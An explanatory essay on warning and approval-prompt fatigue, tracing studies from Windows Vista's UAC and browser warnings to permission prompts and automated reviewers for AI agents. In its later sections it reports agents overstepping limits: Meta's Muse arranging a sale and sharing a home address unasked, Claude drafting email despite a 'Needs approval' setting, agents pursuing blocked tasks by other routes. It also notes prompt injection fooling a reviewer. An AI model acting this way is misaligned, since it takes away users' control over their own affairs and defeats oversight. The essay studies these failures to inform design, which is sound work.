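Windows Vista, released in 2007, had a feature called User Account Control (UAC) that asked for approval before any change that could affect the whole computer, such as installing a program or turning off the firewall. On about 75% of computers, the only account had full administrative rights, and in earlier versions of Windows every program started from such an account had those rights too. Vista ran programs with ordinary rights and gave them full rights only if the user approved a prompt.

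When the prompt appeared, Vista switched to a "secure desktop", a separate display that the user's other programs could not interact with. Without it, a malicious program might have pressed the approval button itself, or imitated the prompt to trick the user into pressing it. The secure desktop gives good assurance that a person answered the real prompt, but not that they read it first.

In *User Account Control*, a 2008 post for Microsoft, Fathi reported that home users with administrative rights approved 89% of the prompts in Vista, and 91% after its first major update. He was concerned that they were answering out of habit. In one laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they had seen a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. When Microsoft tested new designs for Windows 7, 83% of participants could explain why the prompt had appeared.

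In Vista's early months, people saw at least one UAC prompt in 50% of sessions, where a session lasted from logging on to logging off, up to 24 hours. This later fell to 33%, partly because software companies rewrote programs that had required administrative rights unnecessarily. Windows itself still caused about 40% of the prompts. Someone who downloaded a program with Microsoft's browser often had to answer a browser warning and then, immediately, a UAC prompt.

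The rise from 13% to 83% suggests that Vista's prompts were badly designed. But the participants in the later tests were probably seeing the new prompts for the first time, so we can't tell from the result how many would have read the hundredth prompt.

### Why an approval rate does not measure attention

The 91% that worries Fathi doesn't by itself show that people ignore prompts, because careful users also approve harmless requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A careful clerk refuses nine out of ten dangerous requests and mistakenly refuses 1% of the harmless ones, so she approves 98.9% of all requests. Her colleague reads none of the prompts and refuses 1.1% of requests at random. He also approves 98.9%, but he stops only about one dangerous request in 90.

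By this standard, 91% is not high, because a user with perfect judgement would have approved more unless nearly a tenth of the prompts concerned something she didn't want. The rise from 89% could also have a cause other than inattention. As other companies fixed their programs, Windows components came to account for 29 of the 50 most frequent prompts, up from 17, and a careful user would have little reason to refuse those.

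A low approval rate doesn't show that people are paying attention either. Engedy, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *"Shhh...be Quiet!"*, reported that 74% of permission prompts in Google's Chrome browser were requests from websites to send notifications, and that desktop users granted only 10% of these requests. The users may have considered each one, or they may have learned to refuse as automatically as other people approve. Approval rates for AI agents need to be interpreted carefully for the same reason.

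To measure attention, researchers have to compare how often people approve harmless and dangerous requests. Someone who reads and understands the prompts should approve far fewer of the dangerous ones, while someone who doesn't read them will approve both equally often.

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) paid people to evaluate three online games, without mentioning security. The third game was on a website that the researchers secretly ran, and it appeared to need Microsoft software. A message that appeared to come from Windows asked whether to install it. Some participants saw the publisher named as "Microsoft Corporation", while others saw "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with an extra letter and two zeros.

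With a plain message, 64 of 101 people (63%) installed the software from "Microsoft", and 53 of 87 (61%) installed it from "Miicr0s0ft". Both rates are well below the 91% approval for Vista, but the refusals gave almost no protection, because people refused the genuine publisher nearly as often as the fake one. Of the 53 who installed the suspicious software, 44 could not later pick the publisher's name from a list.

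Another version of the message moved a yellow highlight from the "install" option to the publisher's name, and disabled the option for five seconds. About the same share of people as before installed the software from the genuine publisher (56 of 94, or 60%), but only 30 of 96 (31%) installed it from "Miicr0s0ft". The plain design therefore caused at least some of the inattention.

Attention did not always lead to a safe decision. Of 96 participants who had to retype the publisher's name before they could install anything, 31 still installed the suspicious software. Afterwards, 23 of those 31 identified the name correctly, so most had noticed it. In pilot tests, people who had recognised the errors in the name and continued anyway often said their antivirus program would protect them.

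### Browser warnings that people obey

Security specialists long assumed that users ignore almost every warning. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested this with records of more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed in the spring and summer of 2013. The warnings were about malware sites, phishing sites, and faulty certificates. Users could click through any of them, and the table gives the click-through rates.

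| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Faulty certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people obeyed five of the six warnings. Earlier laboratory studies had found that people disobeyed much more often, but those studies had mostly tested older warnings, and people may have been more willing to continue in a laboratory. In one study that Akhawe and Felt discuss, more than 40% of participants said they were, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

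Good judgement could also explain why someone would obey warnings about malicious and phishing sites but click through many certificate warnings. The two browsers used the same list of malicious and phishing sites, and nearly every warning based on it was correct. A certificate warning often meant only that somebody had set up a server badly.

The gap between the browsers for certificate warnings is harder to interpret, partly because their click-through rates were counted differently. By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again at every visit. Akhawe and Felt describe a user who turns back from one site with a faulty certificate and visits another such site nine times. Her click-through rate is 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome for the same behaviour. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when their certificates were faulty, so its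 figures left out cases where people might have been especially careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

They did find signs of fatigue. The most common certificate fault in Chrome, an issuer that the computer did not recognise, accounted for 56% of certificate warnings, and users clicked through 81.8% of these. Expired certificates accounted for 17.6% of warnings, and users clicked through 57.4% of those. People also dismissed the more common warning faster, with about half of the clicks coming within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. We would expect this if repetition reduces attention. However, someone who sees the same warning every morning on her employer's website may click quickly because she recognises it and knows what caused it.

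Other evidence suggests that some people were paying attention. Firefox's last confirmation box was set by default to trust the site permanently, and users unticked that option in 21.3% of cases. But users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, so designers cannot expect people to look for information that the main message leaves out.

### Obeying a warning and judging it

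*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes how Google then tried to improve Chrome's certificate warning. SSL encrypts the connection and checks the certificate. The team wanted users to understand the warning and, if that failed, at least to obey it.

The designers removed terms such as "security certificate" and changed the heading to "Your connection is not private". They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and put the link to continue behind "Advanced". They call this "opinionated design" because it shows people which choice the designers recommend even if they don't read the text.

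An experiment separated the effect of the words from that of the layout. Adherence was 30.9% with the old warning, 32.1% with the new text in the old layout, and 58.3% with both the new text and the new layout. When Google released the new warning to everyone in August 2014, adherence rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% around the end of the year, so the improvement did not come only from novelty. But most users saw at most one certificate warning a month, so they had little chance to get used to the new one.

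The new text hardly improved understanding. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues asked whether somebody who ignored the warning while checking email might get malicious software on their computer or have their email read by a hacker. The second answer was correct, and 37.7% chose it with Chrome's old text. With the new text 49.2% did, about the rate expected from guessing. Asked what a hacker could see if they ignored the warning on a bank's website, 18% correctly chose only their bank statements, whichever text they had read. Most thought the hacker could see everything on the list, including documents on their own computer.

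A user who obeys a warning takes the safe course whether or not there is a danger, while a user who judges it does so only when there is one. If 10 out of 1,000 certificate warnings mark real attacks and users cannot tell which, then at an adherence rate of 37% they avoid 3.7 attacks on average and turn back from 366 harmless sites. At 62%, they avoid 6.2 attacks and turn back from 614 harmless sites. The new layout would therefore prevent 2.5 more attacks, but users would also abandon 248 more harmless visits. Users who could judge the warnings would avoid all ten attacks and still visit all 990 harmless sites.

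The extra abandoned visits may be worthwhile if an attack would do serious damage and the visit to a harmless site can wait. Nearly every warning about malicious software is correct, so people who obey them all get almost the same result as people who judge each one well. But Felt and colleagues could not tell which certificate warnings marked real attacks, so they don't know whether people had become more likely to stop when an attack was real.

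### What Android users noticed and understood

Judging a request takes both attention and understanding, and Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions*, a study from 2012, measured both. At the time, Google's Android phones showed a list of permissions before installing an app, such as permission to read the user's contacts or make phone calls. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. (Many permission requests now appear when an app first needs access, so the figures describe an older kind of prompt.)

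In an online survey of 308 Android users, 17% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Because people may exaggerate their caution, the researchers also watched 25 people install an app on their own phones, then asked them what had been on the page with the permissions. Of the 24 whose attention they could assess, four had looked at the permissions. Ten had not looked this time but knew the page listed them, and the other ten did not know it did.

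Of the ten participants who knew about the permissions but had not looked at them, three said they used to look. One participant had worried about apps that requested her location, but gradually stopped worrying because so many did. About 90% of apps showed a permission warning, so seeing one was little help in judging whether an app was dangerous.

People also understood the permissions poorly. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allowed, and only 3% got all three right. The marking was strict, since respondents had to choose every correct option and no incorrect one. About half of the answers included at least one correct option. The design probably caused some of the mistakes. Android put the permission to call phone numbers under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of respondents thought it let the app charge their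 credit card, while 35% knew that it let the app make calls.

About 20% of the laboratory participants were aware of permissions and understood them reasonably well. Felt and colleagues suggest that this minority could protect everyone else by writing about suspicious permissions in reviews, which 22 of the 25 participants read before installing an app. Employees who report phishing protect their colleagues in a similar way, although a review comes too late for the first people to install the app.

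### What repetition does to attention

Better headings could correct some of the mistakes about permissions, but they might not help the people who had stopped looking at the prompts. To find out whether a good design still works when people see it often, researchers have to show them the same prompt many times.

In a further experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked people to answer the same message as often as they could in five minutes. At first, one line of the message counted how many they had answered, and "yes" was the only answer available. Later, that line told them to answer "no". With a plain message, 14% followed this instruction the first time it appeared. Yellow text on a black background, which had appeared to help when people saw the installation message once, did no better, at 15%. With the moving highlight and the delay, 59% followed the instruction the first time. An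 eye-catching colour may therefore stop working once people are used to it, but a forced pause can still help.

Hardly anyone answers prompts continuously for five minutes at work. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues studied habituation over days and weeks. They first scanned the brains of 15 people, each at the same time of day for five days, while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day the participants looked at 260 images, most of them security warnings. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the others varied, for example with a red background or a jiggling movement.

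As people saw the same warnings repeatedly, activity in visual areas of their brains declined and their eyes stopped at fewer points on the screen. Their attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week. It fell more slowly for warnings whose appearance changed.

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found that people habituated less to warnings whose appearance varied. Schneier (2015), in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, quotes their finding of a "dramatic drop" in visual processing after only the second exposure to a warning. In another brain-scanning study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues concluded that habituation is a natural consequence of how the brain works, not of laziness or carelessness.

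A person may need only a glance to recognise a familiar warning and obey it, so a brain scan cannot show that somebody will make a worse decision. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students chose, installed and ranked three apps from a store that the researchers secretly controlled. Before each installation, the student saw a list of the app's permissions. The researchers told students not to install an app if its list included any of four, such as permission to delete the user's photos, and used a quiz to make sure they knew the four. Students saw about five permission warnings a day, and more than a third of these included a forbidden permission.

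At the start, students in both groups rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings varied in appearance rejected 76%. Varying the look slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the experiment was too short to show whether the benefit would last for months.

The decline is striking because the students knew the rule and had good reason to look, since dangerous requests were far more common than usual. But some of them may have read the warning and installed the app anyway. Nothing bad happened to those who did, and rejecting an app meant finding another. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that people may have stopped believing the warnings, but argue that this was equally true of both groups, so it can't easily explain why the students with varied warnings did better. Habituation probably accounts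 for much of the 21-point gap between the groups, and disbelief may have contributed to the decline in both.

Even a warning that people rarely see may get less attention if they often dismiss other messages. For *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues asked 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. Some saw a security warning after the first picture. Others saw it after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 ordinary messages about their score. The second group paid less attention to the warning and was less likely to obey it, although they had not seen it before in the experiment. The effect was stronger when the warning looked like the score messages. To check whether people were just tired, the researchers showed some of them a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, and concluded that fatigue was not the cause.

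Software companies make their messages look alike so that people can learn to use them quickly. A clerk who dismisses reminders and update notices all morning may therefore pay less attention to an important warning, even if it is rare and clearly written. This decline in attention seems to be a human limit, but designers decide how soon people reach it by choosing how many messages to show and how similar to make them.

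### The cost of finding one danger

Even if the clerk's attention never declined, reading every prompt might not be worth her time. Suppose again that one prompt in 1,000 marks a danger, and that she needs ten seconds to read each one. On average, she has to read 1,000 prompts to find one danger:

1,000 × 10 seconds = 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours.

At $30 an hour, this costs $83. By Herley's inequality, reading the prompts is worthwhile only if catching the danger prevents more than $83 of harm on average. If she recognises only half of the dangers she reads about, catching each one takes 5.6 hours and costs $167. A company might pay that to prevent a theft of $20,000, but probably not to stop a program from changing her browser's home page.

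At five prompts a day, she will meet a real danger about once every 200 working days, which is most of a year. In between, she gets no sign that reading the prompts has achieved anything.

Removing harmless prompts sharply reduces the time it takes to find a real danger. If the designer can remove 900 of the 999 harmless ones, one prompt in 100 marks a danger, and finding it takes about 17 minutes. Rewriting the prompts would save as much time only if people could read each one in one second instead of ten. Fewer prompts should also slow habituation, which shorter text alone would not do.

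Microsoft took this approach in Windows 7. Its January 2009 post, *User Account Control (UAC)*, announced that by default the new version would ask for approval when programs tried to change the computer, but not when users changed Windows settings themselves. A user who has just changed a setting has already shown what she wants. However, several readers of the post asked how Windows would tell a user's clicks from clicks simulated by a program. If it could not, a malicious program might change the settings without the user seeing a prompt.

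## What only the user can tell an AI agent

Windows 7 could leave out some prompts because a user who changed a setting herself had already shown what she wanted. Someone who uses an AI agent has shown less, because she asks for a result and the agent chooses the steps, including some she might never have taken. Supporters of automation hope that software can work out which steps she would accept. Others reply that no system can supply everything she knows about what she would accept.

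The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) describes an agent's mistake. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse, an agent from Facebook's owner Meta, handle the sale. Within a day, Muse had agreed a deal with a stranger, given him Robb's home address, and answered "Yep, I'm here!" when he arrived outside the house late at night. Robb knew nothing about it and was not home.

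People who sell things online often give buyers their address, so software that looked only for dangerous actions would have had little reason to stop that message. There was no attacker, but Robb had not agreed to the deal and was not at home, and Muse had not checked either of these things with him.

### From tool call to approval

An agent that does ask goes through roughly these steps:

1. The model proposes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the details, such as the command to run or the text and recipient of an email.
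2. The agent's software holds the call and checks it against the user's standing rules.
3. If the software has to ask, it pauses the agent and shows the person a description of the call.
4. The person allows or denies the call. Many products also offer to allow all similar calls in future.
5. If the person allows the call, the software runs it and returns the result to the model, which chooses its next step. After a denial, the model may look for another way to finish the task.

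The person's decision depends heavily on how the prompt describes the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compared 21 agent products. Some showed little more than "Allow this action?", while many showed the raw command on a single line. More helpful descriptions existed, such as a full view of the changes to a file or a plan of the whole task, but products did not use them for single commands, which make up most prompts. The clerk who wants to remove duplicate invoices therefore sees `find invoices -name "*copy*" -delete` and has to work out which files it would delete.

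Some products ask the user less often by running the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network connections it can reach. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, can work freely inside its sandbox and needs approval only to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, but the agent can still do things inside it that the user didn't want. If the sandbox for the clerk's agent contains the invoices folder, the agent can delete the signed contract without leaving the sandbox.

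### Why permissions grow

Suppose the agent first asks only to list the invoices with "copy" in their names. The clerk is tired of prompts, so she chooses to allow every command that begins with `find invoices`. She means to approve only searches, but her rule also lets the agent delete the files it finds, because `-delete` comes at the end of the command.

Real users have written much broader rules. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". Python is a programming language, so this rule lets the agent run almost any program it can write, outside the sandbox.

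Each time a user chooses "always allow", the agent gains a permission, and in ordinary work it rarely loses one. Users notice a missing permission because the agent stops, but nothing alerts them when they have granted too many. Wang and colleagues call this buildup "scope creep", and they found no product that showed how permissions had grown during a session. Some products let users narrow permissions in their settings, but according to Wang and colleagues, people rarely do.

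Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, made it even harder to take a permission back. Once a user had let the agent read or delete files in a folder, she could not withdraw that access within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but the old session kept it, and she could reopen that session at any time. The only permanent remedies they found were the computer's own security settings, where available, and uninstalling the app. Yee had warned about the same fault in browsers' cookie settings.

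A permission that expires would avoid much of this, because the user would have to act to keep it rather than to remove it. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), users of Muse can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time.

### What Muse and Dots ask about

Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that Muse will check with the user before "sensitive actions like sending an email or making a purchase". Users also choose which apps Muse can reach and whether it can send email or only read it, and they can change these choices later. A second agent, the Sentinel, reviews whatever Muse tries to send to the internet, and can allow it, block it or refer it to the user. Meta executives told Axios that they were wary of approval fatigue, so Muse can carry out low-risk tasks that the user has already authorised.

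OpenAI says its personal agents, called Dots, have "built-in rules for when to act independently and when to ask for approval", and users can add their own (Engadget, *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*). When a Dot looks for useful things to do in the background, its tools are read-only, so it cannot send a message or change anything in an app.

ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service for Dots, requires a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint for every purchase, as Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports. Like the secure desktop in Windows Vista, the check gives good assurance that the right person approved the purchase, but not that she read the total. A Dot can also make approved purchases with a card the user has saved on a shop's website, according to Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot*.

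A short list of sensitive actions is easy to understand, but it can miss what matters to a particular user. Meta's two examples are emails and purchases, and a chat message to a buyer is neither. If Muse had asked Robb to approve every message while haggling, it would have saved him little work in selling the keyboard. He would probably have been happy to approve only the price and the pickup.

Tom's Guide gives an example of the same problem with money. A user who sets a $100 budget for a coffee maker may only want the agent to look for one, so the magazine advises her to tell her Dot that a budget is a limit, not permission to buy. Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up* reports that OpenAI plans to let people approve purchases in advance by setting spending limits or conditions for particular products. That would mean fewer approval prompts, but the product would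 have to make clear whether a limit also authorises a purchase. Otherwise, the agent may buy a coffee maker when the user only wanted it to look for one.

### Can better models replace the user?

Wang and colleagues argue that people "cannot be engineered away" from such decisions, and two of their reasons are about what users leave out. Requests are often imprecise. "Fix this bug" doesn't specify which files the agent may change, and "read the file and follow its instructions" gives authority to whoever wrote the file. An automated reviewer that checks the agent's actions against the request can't be more precise than the request.

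Users also leave out context that no model can work out from the request. The clerk doesn't mention that the original contract may be in the filing cabinet, because she is thinking about duplicates. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which letting programming agents ask clarifying questions improved their success by up to 74%.

This is their best argument, because a more intelligent agent still can't supply a missing fact. But some facts are missing only from the request. An agent that can read the clerk's email might find a message in which a colleague says where the original is. The study also concerned questions about the task, so it supports asking before the work starts, but not necessarily asking about every command. Wang and colleagues themselves recommend moving more questions to the planning stage.

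They also describe people as the only available authority on whether an action matches their goals. People do know their own goals best, but judging whether an action matches them also requires knowing what the action does. The clerk knows that she wants to keep the contract, but she may not know that the asterisks in the command match its name. If the prompt shows her only the command, she has to decide based on the part she understands least.

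Another of their reasons is that a prompt injection that fools the agent may also fool the model that checks its work. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving some commands. Wang and colleagues think better models will not remove this weakness, because an attacker can use the same method against both the agent and the reviewer. But attackers also deceive people, so although a reviewing model offers no guarantee, it does not follow that a person would do better.

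Finally, Wang and colleagues argue that having people state their intentions directly is more reliable than having a model infer them. If a user allows an agent to read only the files in one project, ordinary software can check every request exactly, and hidden text cannot influence the check. But a rule that software can apply exactly may still not match what the user wants. The people who allowed every command beginning with "python" also stated such a rule directly, but most of them probably wanted fewer interruptions and did not mean to let the agent run any program.

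### Fifteen of 21 products

Wang and colleagues also cite companies' practice as evidence. As of April 2026, 15 of the 21 products they examined asked for approval while the agent was working, 16 let users set boundaries on what it could reach, and 14 let users write rules. None used "intent anchoring", in which software automatically compares the agent's actions with what the user asked for, although five academic papers had proposed it. Wang and colleagues call this a natural experiment in which companies independently discovered that people were more reliable than models.

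Changes to two of the 21 products soon weakened this evidence. In the same month, OpenAI gave Codex an optional reviewer that decides, in place of the user, whether an action may go outside the sandbox. It considers the user's intentions as well as the likely damage. Anthropic's documentation says Claude Code's reviewer, now the default in interactive sessions, blocks anything that "escalates beyond your request", which is close to what Wang and colleagues mean by intent anchoring. So the count of zero, which reflected what companies had released by April, was a poor guide to what they thought possible.

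What companies release is weak evidence of what protects people, whether they release prompts or automated reviewers. A prompt is easy to build, and if something goes wrong, the customer made the decision. An automated reviewer removes an annoyance that might drive customers to a competitor. Trębacz and colleagues had security reasons for replacing prompts, such as users switching off all restrictions to escape them, but they also mention the time lost while agents wait for approval.

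These companies all still consult the user. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule prompts the user even when the automated reviewer is on. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer denied seven of the 720 actions that left the sandbox, and Codex stopped to ask the user after three of those denials. Muse and Dots ask before they buy things. Users make fewer decisions about single actions and more about rules and exceptions. Wang and colleagues recommended letting low-risk actions through and having people review the rest, so the newer products match their advice better than they match their count.

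### Many prompts or an opaque reviewer

Michael and Roesner looked at how much say users have over those rules. The right permission often differs between users. Suppose a company lets its agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule would frustrate a customer who books through a small specialist travel service, and would still be too permissive for one who never wants to share her passport details.

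A review of 21 proposals for letting users set their own permissions, nearly all from academic papers, found three common aims. The first was to demand little effort from users, for example by letting them write rules in plain language or by having a model predict what they would want. The second was to express the rules formally, so that each has a single definite meaning. The third was deterministic enforcement, meaning that the same action under the same rules always gets the same answer. If a model has to judge the action, the answer may vary.

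Each of the 21 proposals pursued at least one of three aims, but none fully met all three. Twelve tried to keep the user's effort low. Five of these also had deterministic enforcement and two had formal rules, but none had both. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

Michael and Roesner think all three aims can be achieved together, since several proposals already combine two. This may be harder than it sounds. If the clerk writes "never share client information", someone or something has to decide which files contain it before software can enforce her rule exactly. A model may get some files wrong, and the software will then enforce those mistakes exactly. Otherwise, the clerk has to go through her files herself.

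They also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, and found that users mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely inspect or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and users could not approve any in advance. In its agent mode, users could not set permissions for the browser it controlled, and it opened Gmail without asking. OpenAI has since withdrawn that mode, according to its help page *ChatGPT agent*. Codex let users turn its automated reviewer on and off, but only for all tools at once, so a user could not have it review web searches while she approved her own emails.

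Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, did not reliably ask for approval even when the user had chosen to be asked. Michael and Roesner set the permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval" and asked for an email. Claude created the draft without asking, and the technical log recorded that no approval was required. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July.

When they asked Claude why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. That is a reasonable inference, since a person who asks for an email presumably wants a draft, but the user had also chosen in the settings to be asked. The only other choices were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so she could not insist on being asked. Even if only the user can say how much she wants to be consulted, her answer doesn't help when the product overrides it.

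### What developers weigh

Asking people how they make these decisions gives some idea of what they can contribute. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software development, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. The table shows some of the considerations participants reported. The last column, which is not part of the survey, gives the question each consideration mainly helps to answer.

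| Consideration | Share of respondents | Is it dangerous, or is it wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| More willing if the agent can only read | 98.1% | Dangerous |
| More willing if the agent works in an isolated environment | 82.2% | Dangerous |
| More willing if the access has clear limits | 81.3% | Dangerous |
| Look harder if the agent would write, delete or gain wider powers | 76.6% | Dangerous |
| Less willing if the agent would delete files | 69.2% | Dangerous |
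| Less willing if the request does not fit the task | 67.3% | Wanted |
| Look harder if the request is unexpected | 63.6% | Wanted |

The volunteers were describing themselves, so the figures are a better guide to what people consider relevant than to how they act after many prompts. Only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. The volunteers also work with software for a living, and can probably understand a command better than the clerk can.

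Nearly all respondents were more comfortable with read-only access, but 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These answers are consistent because read-only access prevents changes to a file but can still reveal a secret. The computer scientist Ebrahim Bagheri told the Los Angeles Times that users can withdraw an agent's access later, but there is "no taking back" what it has already seen.

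Salerno and colleagues conclude that people care whether they can undo an action, as well as what kind of action it is. One interviewee would ask an agent why it was trying to delete something, and relied on backups in case of a mistake. Deleting a backed-up file may be less serious than changing a setting that nobody can restore, even if "delete" looks more alarming in the prompt.

They also warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a preference. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought because of a deadline. A system that learned from those clicks would learn how somebody behaves in a hurry. Wang and colleagues cite a system that predicted people's permission decisions with 85.1% accuracy, but even a system that acted on perfect predictions of the clerk's clicks would repeat the approvals she would regret.

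### Two questions behind one button

Some interviewees complained about actions that they had permitted but had not asked for. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files.

A user answering an approval prompt has to judge both whether the action is dangerous and whether she wanted it. If the clerk tells her agent to destroy the applications of rejected job candidates, she wants the action even though it is irreversible. Codex's reviewer may approve risky actions of this kind when the user has explicitly asked for them. Buying the coffee maker carries little risk, because the shop is honest and she can return it, but she never asked for it.

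Software sometimes cannot determine whether an action is dangerous without knowing what the user wants. Emailing a signed contract to a supplier is ordinary business if the clerk intended it and a leak if she did not, even though the file and the address are the same.

Because there is only one button for both questions, the answer is hard to interpret. "Allow" might mean that the clerk considers the action safe, wants it done, or wants to get on with her work. "Deny" is no clearer. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which eventually stopped asking but continued the task. The interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. A user who refuses to let an agent open her password file may object only to opening that file, in which case the agent is right to look for another way. But she may mean that it should not do anything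 that requires her password.

Software can often find out more about a danger than the clerk can, for example by checking whether a file has a backup or whether a website is on a list of known frauds. Asking her is more useful when the question is what she wants, and can be worthwhile even when there is no danger. Suppose returning an unwanted coffee maker would take her half an hour, which costs $15 at $30 an hour. Checking the purchase beforehand would take ten seconds, or about 8 cents. By Herley's test, asking her is worthwhile if there is more than about a 1 in 180 chance that she doesn't want it, provided she reads the question. An agent that might mistake a budget for an order could easily be wrong that often. Asking before it opens each shop's website would also cost her 8 cents each time, but would hardly ever save her anything.

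## How well people catch harmful actions by AI agents

Asking a person to approve an AI agent's action helps only if they read the question and refuse when they should. In several studies from 2026, researchers measured how often people do this. People stopped about one in seven dangerous actions in one study, and six in ten of the actions they had not asked for in another. The studies put people in very different situations, which probably explains much of the gap.

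### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor had recruited for a coding study. The testers answered approval prompts as they worked in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. The dangerous command did not run even if they approved it.

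The testers refused only 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had refused.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and the reviewer together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, if either could have blocked a command, only six more than the reviewer stopped alone. A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. The testers refused six of the 116 commands the reviewer allowed. They would have refused about 16, or 13.6%, if their refusals had been unrelated to the reviewer's, so the commands the reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

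However, the experiment tested only whether people recognise danger, which software can often judge better than they can. The testers were working on somebody else's project and had few preferences of their own about it. The clerk might refuse a harmless-looking deletion because she remembers that the folder contains a contract, but no tester could have refused one for that kind of reason.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, although the people who answered that many prompts may have differed from the rest, for example by approving faster. Fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the approvals, because even fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Some may have brought a habit of approving from their ordinary work.

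Approving may also have been reasonable. The files did not belong to the testers and the environment existed only for the study, so even a command that wiped everything would have harmed them little, and H in Herley's inequality was close to zero. The vendor recorded only whether people approved, so we can't tell those who did not read the command from those who read it and did not care. The decline during the session is some evidence of inattention, since the stakes were equally low throughout, but the testers may also have become surer that nothing could go wrong. On the other hand, people who know someone is evaluating them may take more care than they would alone.

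Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell whether their refusals reflected judgement or chance. Its customers refuse about 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, they were hardly distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones by the end of a long session.

Anthropic also sells the product that contains the reviewer, and it published these figures to explain why it was making the reviewer the default. The test used clearly dangerous commands, which suits a reviewer meant to block destructive and irreversible actions. These are reasons to be cautious about the 89%, but they matter less for the 13.6%, which depends on what the testers did and not on how good the reviewer is.

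### What people do on their own computers

Claude Code's users have more to lose than the testers did, because the agent works on their own projects. Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of the agent's permission prompts, and its August figures put the rate at 97%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so, as with Windows Vista, the approval rate can't show whether people read the prompts. Users reject the agent's plans far more often than its individual commands, so they don't approve everything it shows them.

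Their settings are more informative, because nobody can catch a dangerous command at a prompt that never appears. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had at least one standing rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without a prompt. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for Python or similar languages that have nearly the same effect. Nearly half of active users had therefore given up most of the protection if these are percentages of all active users, or about a quarter if they are percentages of users with a rule.

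Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either used "bypass permissions" mode, which turns the prompts off, or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. If dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions, and users who see a prompt catch 13.6% of them, as the testers did, then people would catch 0.75 × 13.6%, or about 10%, of all dangerous commands. Broad "don't ask again" rules would lower this further. Some of these users may be acting sensibly, because they run the agent on a machine that contains nothing valuable, but the figures do not show how many.

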